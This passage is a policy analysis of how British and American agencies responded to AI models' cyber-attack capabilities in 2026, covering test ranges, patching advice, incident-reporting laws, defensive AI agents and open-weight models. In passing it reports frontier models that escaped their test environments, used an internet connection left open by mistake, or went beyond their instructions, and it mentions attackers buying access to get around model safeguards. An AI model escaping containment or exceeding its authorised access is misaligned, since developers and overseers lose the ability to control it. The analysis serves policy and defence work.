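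Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the NSA's request is proportionate to the finding. If the best attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a pause looks like an overreaction, but if it takes 2⁸⁰, the companies' restraint may not go far enough. int08h points out that an attack would also be far less serious if it required many signatures from a single device rather than only a public key. As with the government's unpublished benchmark for AI models, outsiders know that a threshold exists but not what it is.

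The companies have good reasons to hide the technique, and even naming a method tells adversaries where to look. But the NSA's guidance has already narrowed the search, so confirming which methods are affected and roughly what resources an attack needs would reveal little more. The companies might also be able to prove their claim without explaining the technique. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green notes that outsiders can easily verify an attack that recovers real keys, whereas experts have to check a subtle speed-up. If the new attack works on smaller curves, independent cryptographers could choose a public key on one that known methods can't break, and the companies could publish the matching secret number *k*. Anyone could then check it by calculating *kP*.

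## Why official advice trails test results

Anthropic and OpenAI have not said exactly when they found the cryptographic weaknesses, so outsiders can't work out how long the US government took to respond. But the dates for Claude Mythos Preview are public, so outsiders can measure the response lag, the time between a capability finding (or a model's release) and an official response to it. Officials gave their first advice within days but took months to change what they were asking for. By December, neither Britain nor the US had responded with a law placing new duties on developers.

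### The timeline

| Date (2026) | Days since 7 April | Step | Force | Growth in capability at the ministers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; US officials warn banks | Advice | × 1 |
| 13 April | 6 | AISI publishes its test results | None | × 1.03 |
| 15 April | 8 | British ministers write to business leaders | Advice | × 1.05 |
| 1 May | 24 | NCSC warns of a patch wave | Advice | × 1.15 |
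| 2 June | 56 | Trump signs the executive order | Binding on federal agencies, voluntary for developers | × 1.4 |
| 22 June | 76 | Five Eyes agencies issue a joint warning | Advice | × 1.5 |
| 12 October | 188 | Britain announces its measures | New duties only under consideration | × 2.9 |
| 1 December | 238 | NCSC asks for patching within hours | Advice | × 3.9 |

The last column assumes that capability doubles every four months (about 122 days), the rate given in the ministers' letter. Capability grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/122) in *d* days. The 188 days to 12 October are about 1.54 doublings, which is roughly a threefold rise (2^1.54 ≈ 2.9). AISI's own estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time gives a factor of 2.5, and its older estimate of eight months gives 1.7.

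These factors measure the length of tasks that models can finish, not the damage the models can do. They also smooth out progress that comes in jumps, each time a developer finishes a new model.

The ministers were able to respond in eight days partly because their April letter asked for essentially the same things as an earlier one. In October 2025, six months before Mythos, the government had written to the companies in the FTSE 100 and FTSE 250, according to DSIT, asking them to make cyber risk a priority for the board, join Early Warning, and require Cyber Essentials in their supply chains.

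New advice took longer, with the patch wave warning coming on day 24. In June the Five Eyes agencies, including the NCSC, wrote that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). The NCSC turned this into a concrete request 162 days later, to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

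The government also took until 24 October, day 200, to announce more money for cyber defence, including £70 million for a centre to track vulnerabilities as they emerge, according to *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026).

How slow the December advice was depends on which model it is measured from. OpenAI published the system card for its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 14 days before the NCSC's post, which is long enough for a rise of only about 8%. GPT-6 Astra, which also took over Zero Energy, had been publicly available (with its safeguards on) since 3 September, 89 days before the advice. The NCSC responded on the day AISI published, so nearly all of the 89-day delay came before there was a published finding to respond to.

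### Whether real attacks have risen

Until the autumn there was little sign of a surge in attacks, although software makers were fixing more flaws. Microsoft patched a record 570 in July, some 620 in August and roughly 972 in September, according to Ars Technica's *Why this month's Microsoft patch release is a doozy* (2026). Carrier Management (2026) reported on 29 July that the surge in discoveries had brought no rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited. Martin found on 22 September that patches had reached record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

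The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws from the first half of 2026 that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which CyberScoop (2026) reports was in line with the rate for all flaws disclosed in the period. Because 14 is a small number, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, but a large difference from the overall rate would probably have shown up.

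VulnCheck's result is good evidence that publishing AI-found flaws had not given attackers many easy targets, but much weaker evidence about attackers' own use of AI, because a criminal who finds a flaw with a model has no reason to report it. The figures also leave out most of what AI had found. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but only 126 had entered the public catalogue of flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

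In October, attackers exploited PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other web platforms. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) describes the flaws as discovered by AI. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that details leaked before a planned coordinated disclosure, and PHP's developers released patches on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attacks came four days before the patches and that mass exploitation began shortly after their release.

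Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counted 24 compromised firewalls after attacks on targets in four countries. The NCSC sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about the flaws. Delgado (2026), in *PHP2Shell Hits Government Network with AI Post-Exploit Tools*, adds that attackers used AI agents after breaking into a government body's network. This claim deserves some caution because it comes from a brief report on a small specialist site. If it is right, AI helped both to find the flaws and to carry out what the intruders did afterwards.

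The attacks observed so far still fall short of those that AISI simulates. Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* reports that, as of July, the NCSC had not detected any attack that used fully autonomous AI. The "marked rise" that the NCSC described in November was in AI-assisted attacks. An agency that waited for a surge before issuing advice would have had little to say until October.

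### Missing defenders and missing attacks

Most agencies spoke earlier. US officials warned the banks on the day of Anthropic's announcement, and Singapore's agency gave detailed advice while saying it had no indication of misuse. Well before Mythos, an NCSC assessment covering the period to 2027 judged it "highly likely" that AI tools would give more states and criminals the ability to break into networks. So the lag in advice doesn't come from a general habit of waiting for attacks.

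The events of December are harder to interpret because the NCSC revised its advice only a week after reporting the rise in AI-assisted attacks. Real intrusions also seem to have influenced decisions about binding duties. Britain did not say it would consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents until models had broken into real organisations during tests.

A better explanation for the advice is that AISI's spring tests had no active defenders. It was hard to justify telling a well-defended company that it was in danger when nobody had tested a model on a well-defended network. The December case supports this, since the NCSC changed its advice as soon as AISI had a result from a hardened range. But officials could have given stronger advice without tests against active defenders. Zero Energy had no security team responding to alarms either, and the NCSC acted anyway. Singapore's agency asked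 for immediate fixes to exposed systems on 15 April, when British ministers were still recommending a certificate with a 14-day limit for fixes.

Filling that gap also takes time. In April AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the most capable models, and that it would work on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy took five months to build and still had no incident response. At the ministers' rate of doubling every four months, capability grows about 2.4 times in five months. AISI therefore has to design each range for models much stronger than any it can test during the build.

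### Separate jobs and secret findings

The dates don't support blaming the lag in Britain on a slow handover between AISI, which tests models, and the NCSC, which advises on defence. The ministers wrote two days after AISI published its April results, and in December the NCSC and AISI published on the same day. They had also worked together on AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the NCSC helped review the design of Zero Energy.

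The division of labour may explain some mismatches in content, such as the lack of a logging requirement in Cyber Essentials and the conflicting letters from ministers and Ofcom. Someone responsible for both the testing and the advice might have caught these.

Secrecy can't explain the British lag, because AISI published its results on both The Last Ones and Zero Energy. It explains more of the lag in the American cases. A small developer can't prepare for a review framework it has never seen. In cryptography, according to the New York Times, the NSA asked the companies to pause some weeks before anyone warned the public. Keeping a finding secret can shorten the lag for the few people who hear about it privately, as the bank chiefs did in April, and lengthen it for everyone else.

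PHP2Shell shows why people accept that trade. Attackers were exploiting the flaws before a fix existed, and during those four days even an organisation that installed every patch within an hour could not have patched them. A public warning then could have advised defenders to take vulnerable systems offline, but it would also have helped more attackers find the flaws. The argument for secrecy is weaker once a fix is available, and it never applied to general advice such as segmenting networks.

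### Organisations that have not done the basics

Officials have to base their advice on what organisations can currently do. According to figures from the telecoms company Verizon, reported by TechInformed, organisations in 2025 fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. A company that takes 43 days to fix a flaw under active attack won't cut that to hours just because officials advise it, and even 14 days would be a big improvement.

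The best explanation for why the April letter repeated the one from October 2025 is probably that a new finding about AI doesn't change what a company with unpatched servers should do first.

But that only explains what officials told the companies that were furthest behind. They could have given stronger organisations a second, more demanding list in April, as the NCSC did in December when it addressed its priorities to technical teams. Ministers also seem to have lost confidence in the basics quite quickly. In May, a month after recommending traditional cyber protections, they warned that these alone were no longer enough, according to the UK government's *Government steps up action to strengthen cyber defences*.

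If the real obstacle was that small firms found the basics too expensive, the government could have acted sooner, because it did not need a test result to justify a discount. On 3 November, 210 days after the Mythos announcement, the cyber security minister, Baroness Lloyd, announced a 75% discount on Cyber Essentials for businesses up to medium size. Poireault gives the reduced price as £80 to £125 plus VAT, which implies a full price of about £320 to £500.

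### The cost of a false alarm

Security agencies need people to believe their warnings. A company whose staff work through a weekend to install emergency patches, and then hears of no attacks, may ignore the next warning. Epoch AI recorded in June that sceptics were already accusing Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do. If the sceptics had been right, an agency that had simply repeated Anthropic's claims would have shared the blame.

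The NCSC's carefully hedged wording in December fits this explanation. The Five Eyes warning, with its unexplained timeline of months, fits it badly.

The difference may lie in what the agencies asked organisations to do. The Five Eyes agencies recommended actions that they admitted were not new, such as patching faster and limiting access, which benefit an organisation even if the predicted attacks never come. In December the NCSC asked some organisations to take systems offline, and those organisations would have good reason to be annoyed if the threat proved imaginary. Fear of false alarms seems to deter agencies from making disruptive requests more than from using alarming language.

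### How long a law takes

By 12 October, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had been before Parliament for eleven months. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) notes that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 carried it over to the next session. If AI attack capability doubles every 4 to 4.7 months, it would have grown five to seven times over those eleven months. Any clause describing AI attacks as they stood when drafting began would have been badly out of date before MPs finished with the Bill. A law can avoid this by setting a general duty and letting a regulator fill in the technical detail.

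Meanwhile the government relied on businesses to sign up voluntarily. SecurityWeek reported in July that the Cyber Resilience Pledge had 60 founding signatories. By early November more than 230 businesses had signed, which is decent growth for a pledge but still a tiny share of British businesses.

Slow legislation explains why neither country had new statutory duties for developers by December, but not every delay in binding measures, because governments can move fast with powers they already have. In June the US put export controls on two Anthropic models soon after their release. The NCSC can also change Cyber Essentials without an Act of Parliament, and it gave organisations about five months' notice of the version that took effect in April 2026. With the same notice, a shorter deadline for internet-facing systems published in May would have applied from October.

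### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a version of this problem across AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts wrote at the request of the nations that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems quickly become more capable, while evidence about their risks is "slow to emerge", according to a passage of the report quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026). Policymakers can't always wait for perfect evidence. But if they act on too little, they may impose a rule that doesn't work or one that burdens people for no benefit, as the consultancy One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* points out.

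In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, before anyone knows what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, too many people depend on it for anyone to change it easily. Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant have written about a related "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law that governs it.

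Faster procedures help when officials already know what they want to require and Parliament is slow to approve it, which roughly describes incident reporting in Britain. They help much less when evidence is missing, because officials would only make a badly informed decision sooner. In April, a faster procedure could not have shown how Mythos Preview would perform against a hardened network.

Evidence about AI attacks also goes out of date unusually quickly. Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, the industrial range, but only a month later, on 13 May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished it (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If an agency waits for thorough evidence about a model, few people may still be using that model by the time the evidence is ready.

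How much this matters depends on whether a mistake can be undone. An organisation that disconnects a server on the NCSC's advice can reconnect it the same day, but a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. The same weak evidence can therefore justify disconnecting a server early and waiting to publish weights.

### When a lag is sound judgement

Cooling Tower also shows the value of not reacting to every result. The Australian Signals Directorate's confidence in existing controls rested partly on failures like the one on Cooling Tower, and that confidence looked much less justified two weeks after it published its advice. AISI had also revised its doubling time sharply in February. An agency that rewrote its guidance after each of these findings would have issued several sets of instructions in half a year, and many organisations need longer than that to carry out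 one.

Rushed defensive changes can also cause damage. In the blog post that Martin reported on, Dave Chismon of the NCSC gave the examples of a patch that takes down a company's VPN and a firewall rule that stops part of the business from working. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between such an accident and an attack, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". Attacks had not surged by late September, so a company that took care over its patching that summer instead of rushing probably lost little by it.

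These are good reasons to delay some steps, but officials can use them to excuse almost any delay. A delay is sound if the step depends on evidence that someone is still collecting and officials act soon after it arrives. It starts to look like neglect if officials already had the evidence they needed, or if nobody was trying to collect it. Officials could make the difference clear by announcing in advance which result would change their advice. British officials do not appear to have done this in April.

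| British step | Lag | Evidence it had to wait for | Was the lag sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking every organisation to redo old risk analyses | 238 days from the Mythos announcement | A result from a hardened network | Mostly. AISI was building the range, and the NCSC acted the same day |
| Asking for exposed systems to be patched within hours | 238 days from the Mythos announcement | Very little. Singapore asked for something similar on day 8 | Hard to defend for large organisations |
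| Cutting the price of Cyber Essentials | 210 days from the Mythos announcement | None | No |
| Requiring reports of serious AI incidents | Still under consideration 83 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion | Details of the summer's incidents, mostly public by mid-September | So far, but less so with each month |

On patching, the NCSC could argue that few British firms would have been able to comply in April. That is a fair answer for a firm of eight people, but much less convincing for banks, telecoms companies and large hospitals, which have technical teams and were already facing attackers who exploit new flaws within hours.

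## What a response scaled to autonomous attack would involve

Banks and hospitals could have patched faster in April, but a firm of eight people probably could not. A sensible response therefore needs different expectations for different organisations, and criteria for when a measure is worth paying for.

### A break-even rule

A measure is worth its yearly cost *C* when

*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of a serious attack in a given year, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *e* is the share of that loss the measure would avert.

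Take an invented company that could keep staff on call to patch its internet-facing systems within hours. This would cost £40,000 a year. A serious attack would cost the company £2 million, and fast patching would avert half of the expected loss. The company breaks even at

*p* = £40,000 ÷ (£2,000,000 × 0.5) = 4%.

Suppose the company had estimated its yearly risk at 2%. Fast patching would have averted £20,000 of expected loss a year, which is less than it cost. If the company raises its estimate to 5% because of a capability finding, the same patching averts £50,000 a year and is worth buying, even though the advice hasn't changed. This is the best defence of agencies that repeat old advice after a new test.

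No test measures *p* directly. A cyber range measures how often a model succeeds once somebody has aimed it at a target, and *p* also depends on how many people want to attack this company and have a model that will help them. But the company only has to judge whether *p* is above or below 4%.

A finding can also change *e*. If attackers start using flaws that have no fix yet, fast patching might avert only 30% of the loss. At a 5% risk, fast patching would then be worth £30,000 a year, and the company should consider spending the money on something else, such as recovery. Zero Energy may have had both effects, since it gave organisations reason to expect more attacks and to expect less from patching alone.

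Measures also overlap. If patching halves an expected loss of £100,000, a monitoring service that prevents half of the remaining loss is worth £25,000. A company that added up the benefits its suppliers advertise would therefore spend too much.

### Shared flaws and other people's losses

The rule treats each company separately. If a thousand companies each have a 5% yearly risk of attack and the attacks are independent, about 50 companies suffer one in a typical year, and the number nearly always falls between 36 and 64. If they all run the same software and a single flaw exposes them together, there might be no attacks for 19 years and then a thousand in one week. The average is the same, but in that week there would be too few specialists to help everyone. Recovery would take longer, so *L* would rise for every victim.

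Insurers face the same difficulty because they depend on most customers not claiming at once. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opens a lawsuit against five AI companies, cites a warning that Anthropic gave investors in November. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry may be able to underwrite.

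The rule also counts only the losses of whoever pays for the measure. Suppose an attack on the invented company would cost its customers and suppliers another £3 million. At a 2% risk, fast patching is worth £20,000 to the company and £50,000 to everyone together. The company will reasonably refuse to spend £40,000 on it, even though the combined benefit is greater than the cost.

Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, told Computer Weekly in 2025 that companies "by and large, try to behave rationally". If he is right, better warnings won't fix this part of the problem. Governments will have to change what companies pay, through subsidies, legal liability or binding duties.

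### Measures, costs and evidence

| Who acts | Measure | How fast | Main cost | Evidence that it would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Take systems off the internet | Days to weeks | Lost services, less convenient logins | Good, since recent attackers mostly used familiar weaknesses |
| Organisations | Patch exposed systems within hours | From the next patch | On-call staff, some failed updates | Good for known flaws, none for flaws without a fix |
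| Organisations | Separate networks | Months | Redesign, extra administration | Mixed. Mythos Preview struggled with it, and the Astra models did not |
| Organisations | Rehearse recovery | Weeks, then yearly | Staff time | Untested against AI, but useful however the intruder got in |
| Software makers | Safer design, backed by liability | Years | Slower releases, higher prices | Indirect |
| AI developers | Vet users of the strongest models | Weeks | Defenders outside the scheme wait | Good for widely used software |
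| AI developers | Protect model weights | Before training ends | Slower research | Little is public |
| Governments | Help weak organisations | Months | Public money | Indirect |
| Governments | Plan for attacks by AI agents | Months | Small | Untested |
| Governments | Require incident reports | About a year | Small | Fairly good, from the summer's intrusions |
| Governments | Impose security duties | A year or more | Compliance and inspection | Depends on enforcement |
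| Governments | Agree limits internationally | Years | Concessions to rivals | None yet |

An organisation starts with an inventory, because staff can't patch servers they have forgotten. KBY Technologies suggests listing every service that outsiders can reach, naming an owner for each, and marking those that staff can't patch within a day. New Zealand's NCSC gives priority to administrators' login pages, old systems and industrial equipment. The board can then track how many hours pass between a supplier's release of a patch and its installation on exposed systems.

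Rehearsed recovery deserves more attention than it gets. It reduces the loss from a successful attack (*L*) but not the probability of one (*p*), so it works equally well whether the attacker used a stolen password or a flaw that a model discovered that morning. A company that can rebuild its systems in three days will lose much less in either case than one that needs a month, although rebuilding won't get stolen data back.

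**Software makers.** A software maker that repairs flaws one at a time will struggle to keep up with AI models that continually find more, as Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests. For organisations that search their own code with AI, New Zealand's NCSC advises fixing root causes and whole classes of flaw. This often means rewriting old code, work that customers rarely notice or pay for.

Liability for security flaws would give software makers a financial reason to deal with them, since customers now bear most of the loss. Making them pay for every flaw would be too harsh, because all large programs have flaws, and it could drive away the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. A narrower rule could cover companies that sell software and then leave known serious flaws unfixed. British policy in this area has moved slowly. The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic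 policy agenda' as government efforts stall* described the NCSC as apparently exasperated by years of delay to new cyber security legislation.

**AI developers.** Programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak show that vetted access is practical. The weak point is how developers and officials choose participants. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US criteria for trusted partners to be "function-based", which would presumably give more weight to what an organisation maintains or operates than to how large a customer it is. A volunteer team behind a widely used program could then qualify ahead of a large company.

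Vetting users doesn't stop someone who steals a model's weights. A thief can run the model without its safeguards, and the developer can't ban them. Others would bear most of the resulting losses, so the developer has too little reason to spend on protection. California already requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, according to Brookings. This is a start, but a published description doesn't show that the protection works.

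In 2025 the NCSC predicted that there would "almost certainly be a digital divide" between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. Basic protection is fairly cheap. fromIT advertises help with Cyber Essentials from £595 and security software from £4 per device a month, or £1,075 a year for a firm with ten devices. If an attack would cost the firm £50,000 and this protection prevented half of that loss, the firm would break even at a yearly risk of 4.3%. But the £1,075 excludes the owner's time, and many small firms have nobody who knows what to buy. Government grants would solve only part of this problem. Shared services, in which one public or regional team watches over many small organisations, would probably do more.

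Britain has begun planning for major incidents involving AI agents. Such a plan needs to settle who can ask a developer to cut off an account outside working hours, and what responders do when the attacker is running an open-weight model and no developer can cut off access. Organisations need a smaller plan for the agents they run themselves. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that the NCSC recommended sandboxing, logging and human oversight for these agents, as well as an emergency shutdown.

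### What state reporting laws would catch

The summer's intrusions are a useful test of California's SB 53, which was already in force when they came to light. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. The deadline falls to 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

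Whether the law covered the intrusions depends on what counts as an incident, and summaries of the law differ on this. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes loss of control as reportable when it causes death or bodily injury. None of the summer's cases caused either. The Future of Privacy Forum also includes major property damage, and lists a separate category for models that deliberately evade their developer's safeguards.

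That category might fit the OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment on the way to Hugging Face. It fits the incidents at Irregular much less well, because those models used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. A law written for catastrophes could therefore fail to cover near misses whose lessons would help prevent one.

The other limitation is that the reports are confidential. The California bill exempts them from the state's public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that officials may share them with the governor, legislators and the federal government. Confidentiality protects sensitive details, but a report about a testing company that several developers use would help most if the other developers heard about it. An official could send them a short warning without naming anyone.

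New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's and California's requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. A New York incident report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a model the developer was using internally. Developers will have 72 hours to file the report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

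*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. This helps when capabilities change faster than legislatures act, because the office could clarify what counts as a reportable near miss without waiting for a new statute. But victims have no right to sue under the law, and IRMI notes that enforcement belongs to the state attorney general.

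A British law could adopt New York's deadline and rule-making power, but it should define incidents more broadly. It could count any unauthorised access to an outside system by a developer's model as an incident. That test would be clear enough, and it would have covered every break-in the four developers disclosed.

### Defence run by AI

If models can attack a network at any hour, defenders will want models that are always ready to respond. In July, according to Computer Weekly, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, described a future in which "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents defend against them, without necessarily needing a human to intervene. The agency is building this capability, called Cyber Shield, for government networks and critical infrastructure.

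Two months later his colleague Chismon (2026), in *One does not simply defend agentically*, explained why defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He started from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker has to ask whether an exploit exists for a given flaw, while a defender has to ask whether the business will accept an outage for the fix.

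Attackers get clearer feedback than defenders and lose less when they fail, so Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

His argument is convincing for changes to live systems but weaker for software makers, who can search their own code for flaws before release, check whether an exploit works, and test the repair on a copy. They get feedback about as clear as an attacker's and risk little if they are wrong. So AI may favour defenders in software development even while it favours attackers in network operations.

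Attackers also lack good feedback on whether anyone has noticed them. GPT-6 Astra scored barely higher than its predecessor at staying unnoticed, although its other hacking skills improved a great deal. One evaluator's scores can't establish the reason, but this pattern is what one would expect if Chismon is right about feedback.

Martin reports that the NCSC suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one employee's laptop at 3 a.m. affects one person, and staff can undo it in the morning, so an agent could reasonably do it without approval. Changing a hospital's main firewall could stop doctors from reaching patient records, so a person should approve it.

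Human approval also need not make defence too slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, which is enough time for someone to wake up and make a decision if an alarm goes off. The time available could shrink quickly, because another improvement as large as the one between the two Astra models would bring the median run below six hours.

Giving a defensive AI agent administrator rights across government networks would be risky, because models went beyond their instructions in tests over the summer. New Zealand's NCSC advises running AI searches for flaws in a sandbox, ideally away from live systems, with only the permissions the task needs. It also warns that using AI as an online service may send an organisation's source code to the supplier.

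AISI and the NCSC were more optimistic in March, writing of "game-changing improvements for defence". They may still prove right, but in October the NCSC (2026) was adding a chapter on AI to its research problem book, and Chismon had acknowledged that nobody had worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe. Organisations should use AI now to find flaws and sort alerts, but should not delay ordinary security work in the hope that agents will do it for them.

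### What open-weight models do to access control

Once attackers can download a model about as capable as a restricted one, the restricted model's vetting, account bans, refusals and monitoring no longer protect anyone from attacks at that level of skill. Securing its weights no longer helps either, because attackers have no reason to steal them.

Some attackers already get around the controls on closed models by buying access from illegal resellers, as Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026).

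Restricting a closed model therefore buys only some months, and only the repairs that people make in that time prevent any harm.

Governments could instead restrict the release of open weights. The argument for this is that nobody can reverse a release. But a British or American rule would not bind Moonshot, whose model led the open-weight field in early December. It would also leave defenders with fewer inexpensive models that they can run on their own machines without sending their code to anyone.

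An effective limit would need agreement among the few countries whose companies train the strongest models, including the US and China. A narrow agreement looks more achievable than a general one. It might, for example, require developers to test a model against a hardened range before publishing its weights and, if the model succeeds, to delay publication for a fixed period so that software makers can use it first. However, the US and China don't have much reason to trust each other's tests, and the weights would still be published after the delay.

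### Five positions and their strongest cases

Security agencies, which have the best evidence about real attacks, mostly favour doing *the basics, faster*. The NCSC wrote in November that good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen, and that the attackers' tools were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, according to Martin. Under the break-even rule, old advice also becomes more valuable as attacks become more likely. But agencies see noisy attacks more readily than quiet ones, so their evidence may understate attackers' skill. The NCSC warned that attackers might prioritise stealth in future tools.

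The case for restricting models is that one company's decision protects millions of people, including those who will never install a patch. No campaign to improve basic security has come close to that. A restriction also need not depend only on a developer's opinion of its own product. Constantin reports that AISI's results on Zero Energy supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. But the protection lasts only while the restricted model is clearly ahead of open-weight models.

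Supporters of binding duties can point out that voluntary schemes have had years to work, yet only about 3% of British businesses with employees hold Cyber Essentials. Many of the others may be acting sensibly given the costs they bear themselves, so more urgent appeals won't be enough. Duties should start with hospitals, banks and large suppliers. Cost is a weak objection there because a failure hurts many people who had no say in the budget, but it is a serious objection for small firms.

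The most drastic proposal is to halt development. On 12 November, four American nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They allege that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property, such as computer systems. The practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

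The plaintiffs' argument for a halt is stronger than it may sound. The developers say that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and in most industries a company that said this about its product would have to stop selling it. The plaintiffs add that the companies neither fully understand their models nor have a reliable way to control them, and the summer's intrusions are evidence for this. If they are right, patching and vetted access only manage the side effects of a process that nobody controls, and today's models are "the least capable they will ever be".

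How convincing this is depends on the harm in question. If *L* includes human extinction, the break-even rule favours a halt even when *p* is tiny. It would also favour almost any other measure, so the argument depends on whether the estimate of *p* is credible, which evidence about hacking can't settle. The complaint relies heavily on executives' warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". These are informed opinions, but the executives also have products to promote.

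A halt looks like a poor response if network attacks are the only concern. It would leave in place the models that have already beaten Zero Energy, and it would not bind developers outside the lawsuit. If those developers kept going, open-weight models would catch up with the frozen ones within months, and defenders would lose their lead. Stopping particular training runs or tests when containment fails, as OpenAI did in September, deals with the intrusions and sacrifices far less.

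Others would *hold back*, because they think the tests overstate the danger. AISI's ranges had no security team responding to alarms, the testers had switched off safeguards, and only 1.3% of the AI-found flaws in VulnCheck's figures had led to attacks. The industry also has a record of false alarms. Ciaran Martin recalled "a lot of hype in the past" about more and more catastrophes. This argument is persuasive against expensive or irreversible steps based on a single test. It is much less persuasive against patching and tested backups, which help even without AI attackers, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks since September has weakened it further.

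### When to step up and when to relax

Governments could settle some of these arguments in advance by announcing what evidence would change their response. The triggers below are a synthesis of the six cases. No agency has adopted them, and the numbers are judgements that officials should replace with better ones. Moving up a level means going from advice to a regulator's expectation, from an expectation to a binding duty, or from any of these to restricting a model.

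| What people can observe | Move up if | Move down if |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on ranges with a security team responding | A model wins at least half its runs. Regulators then expect large organisations to follow the December advice | Defenders stop the leading models in nine runs out of ten, on two different ranges |
| Confirmed criminal attacks that AI ran from start to finish | Two hit essential services within three months. Patching and monitoring become binding duties there | Investigators look for such attacks for a year and find none |
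| Share of AI-found flaws that attackers exploit | It passes 3% over six months. Agencies shorten patching deadlines | It stays near the rate for all flaws for a year |
| Outside attempts to break a public model's safeguards | Testers can repeatedly get help with a whole attack. The developer limits the model to vetted users | The developer repairs the safeguards and new testers fail |
| Intrusions by models during developers' tests | One happens after the developer has declared its containment fixed. An outside auditor must approve further tests | The auditor finds no serious escape in a year |
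| Open-weight models on a hardened range | One succeeds. Governments stop counting on access control at that level and put the money into recovery and help for weak organisations | Never, since nobody can recall the copies |

The 3% figure is deliberately above the 2.2% that VulnCheck's early data could allow by chance. Using two defended ranges before relaxing the response reduces the risk that one unusually strong team creates a false sense of safety.

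Counts of banned accounts would be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more attackers, more customers or better detection. The banned users' activities would be more informative. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About two thirds of these users had used AI to make attack tools, such as malware. A shift towards running complete intrusions would be a worrying sign even if the total number of bans stayed flat.

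Any restriction on a model should also expire after a few months unless officials renew it with fresh evidence. Advice doesn't need an expiry date, because organisations can ignore it once it stops being useful. The trigger based on criminal attacks is the hardest to use, since victims often don't report them and investigators may not be able to tell an AI agent from a fast human team. Officials would need to fund investigations before they could take a year with few reported AI attacks as evidence that few had occurred.
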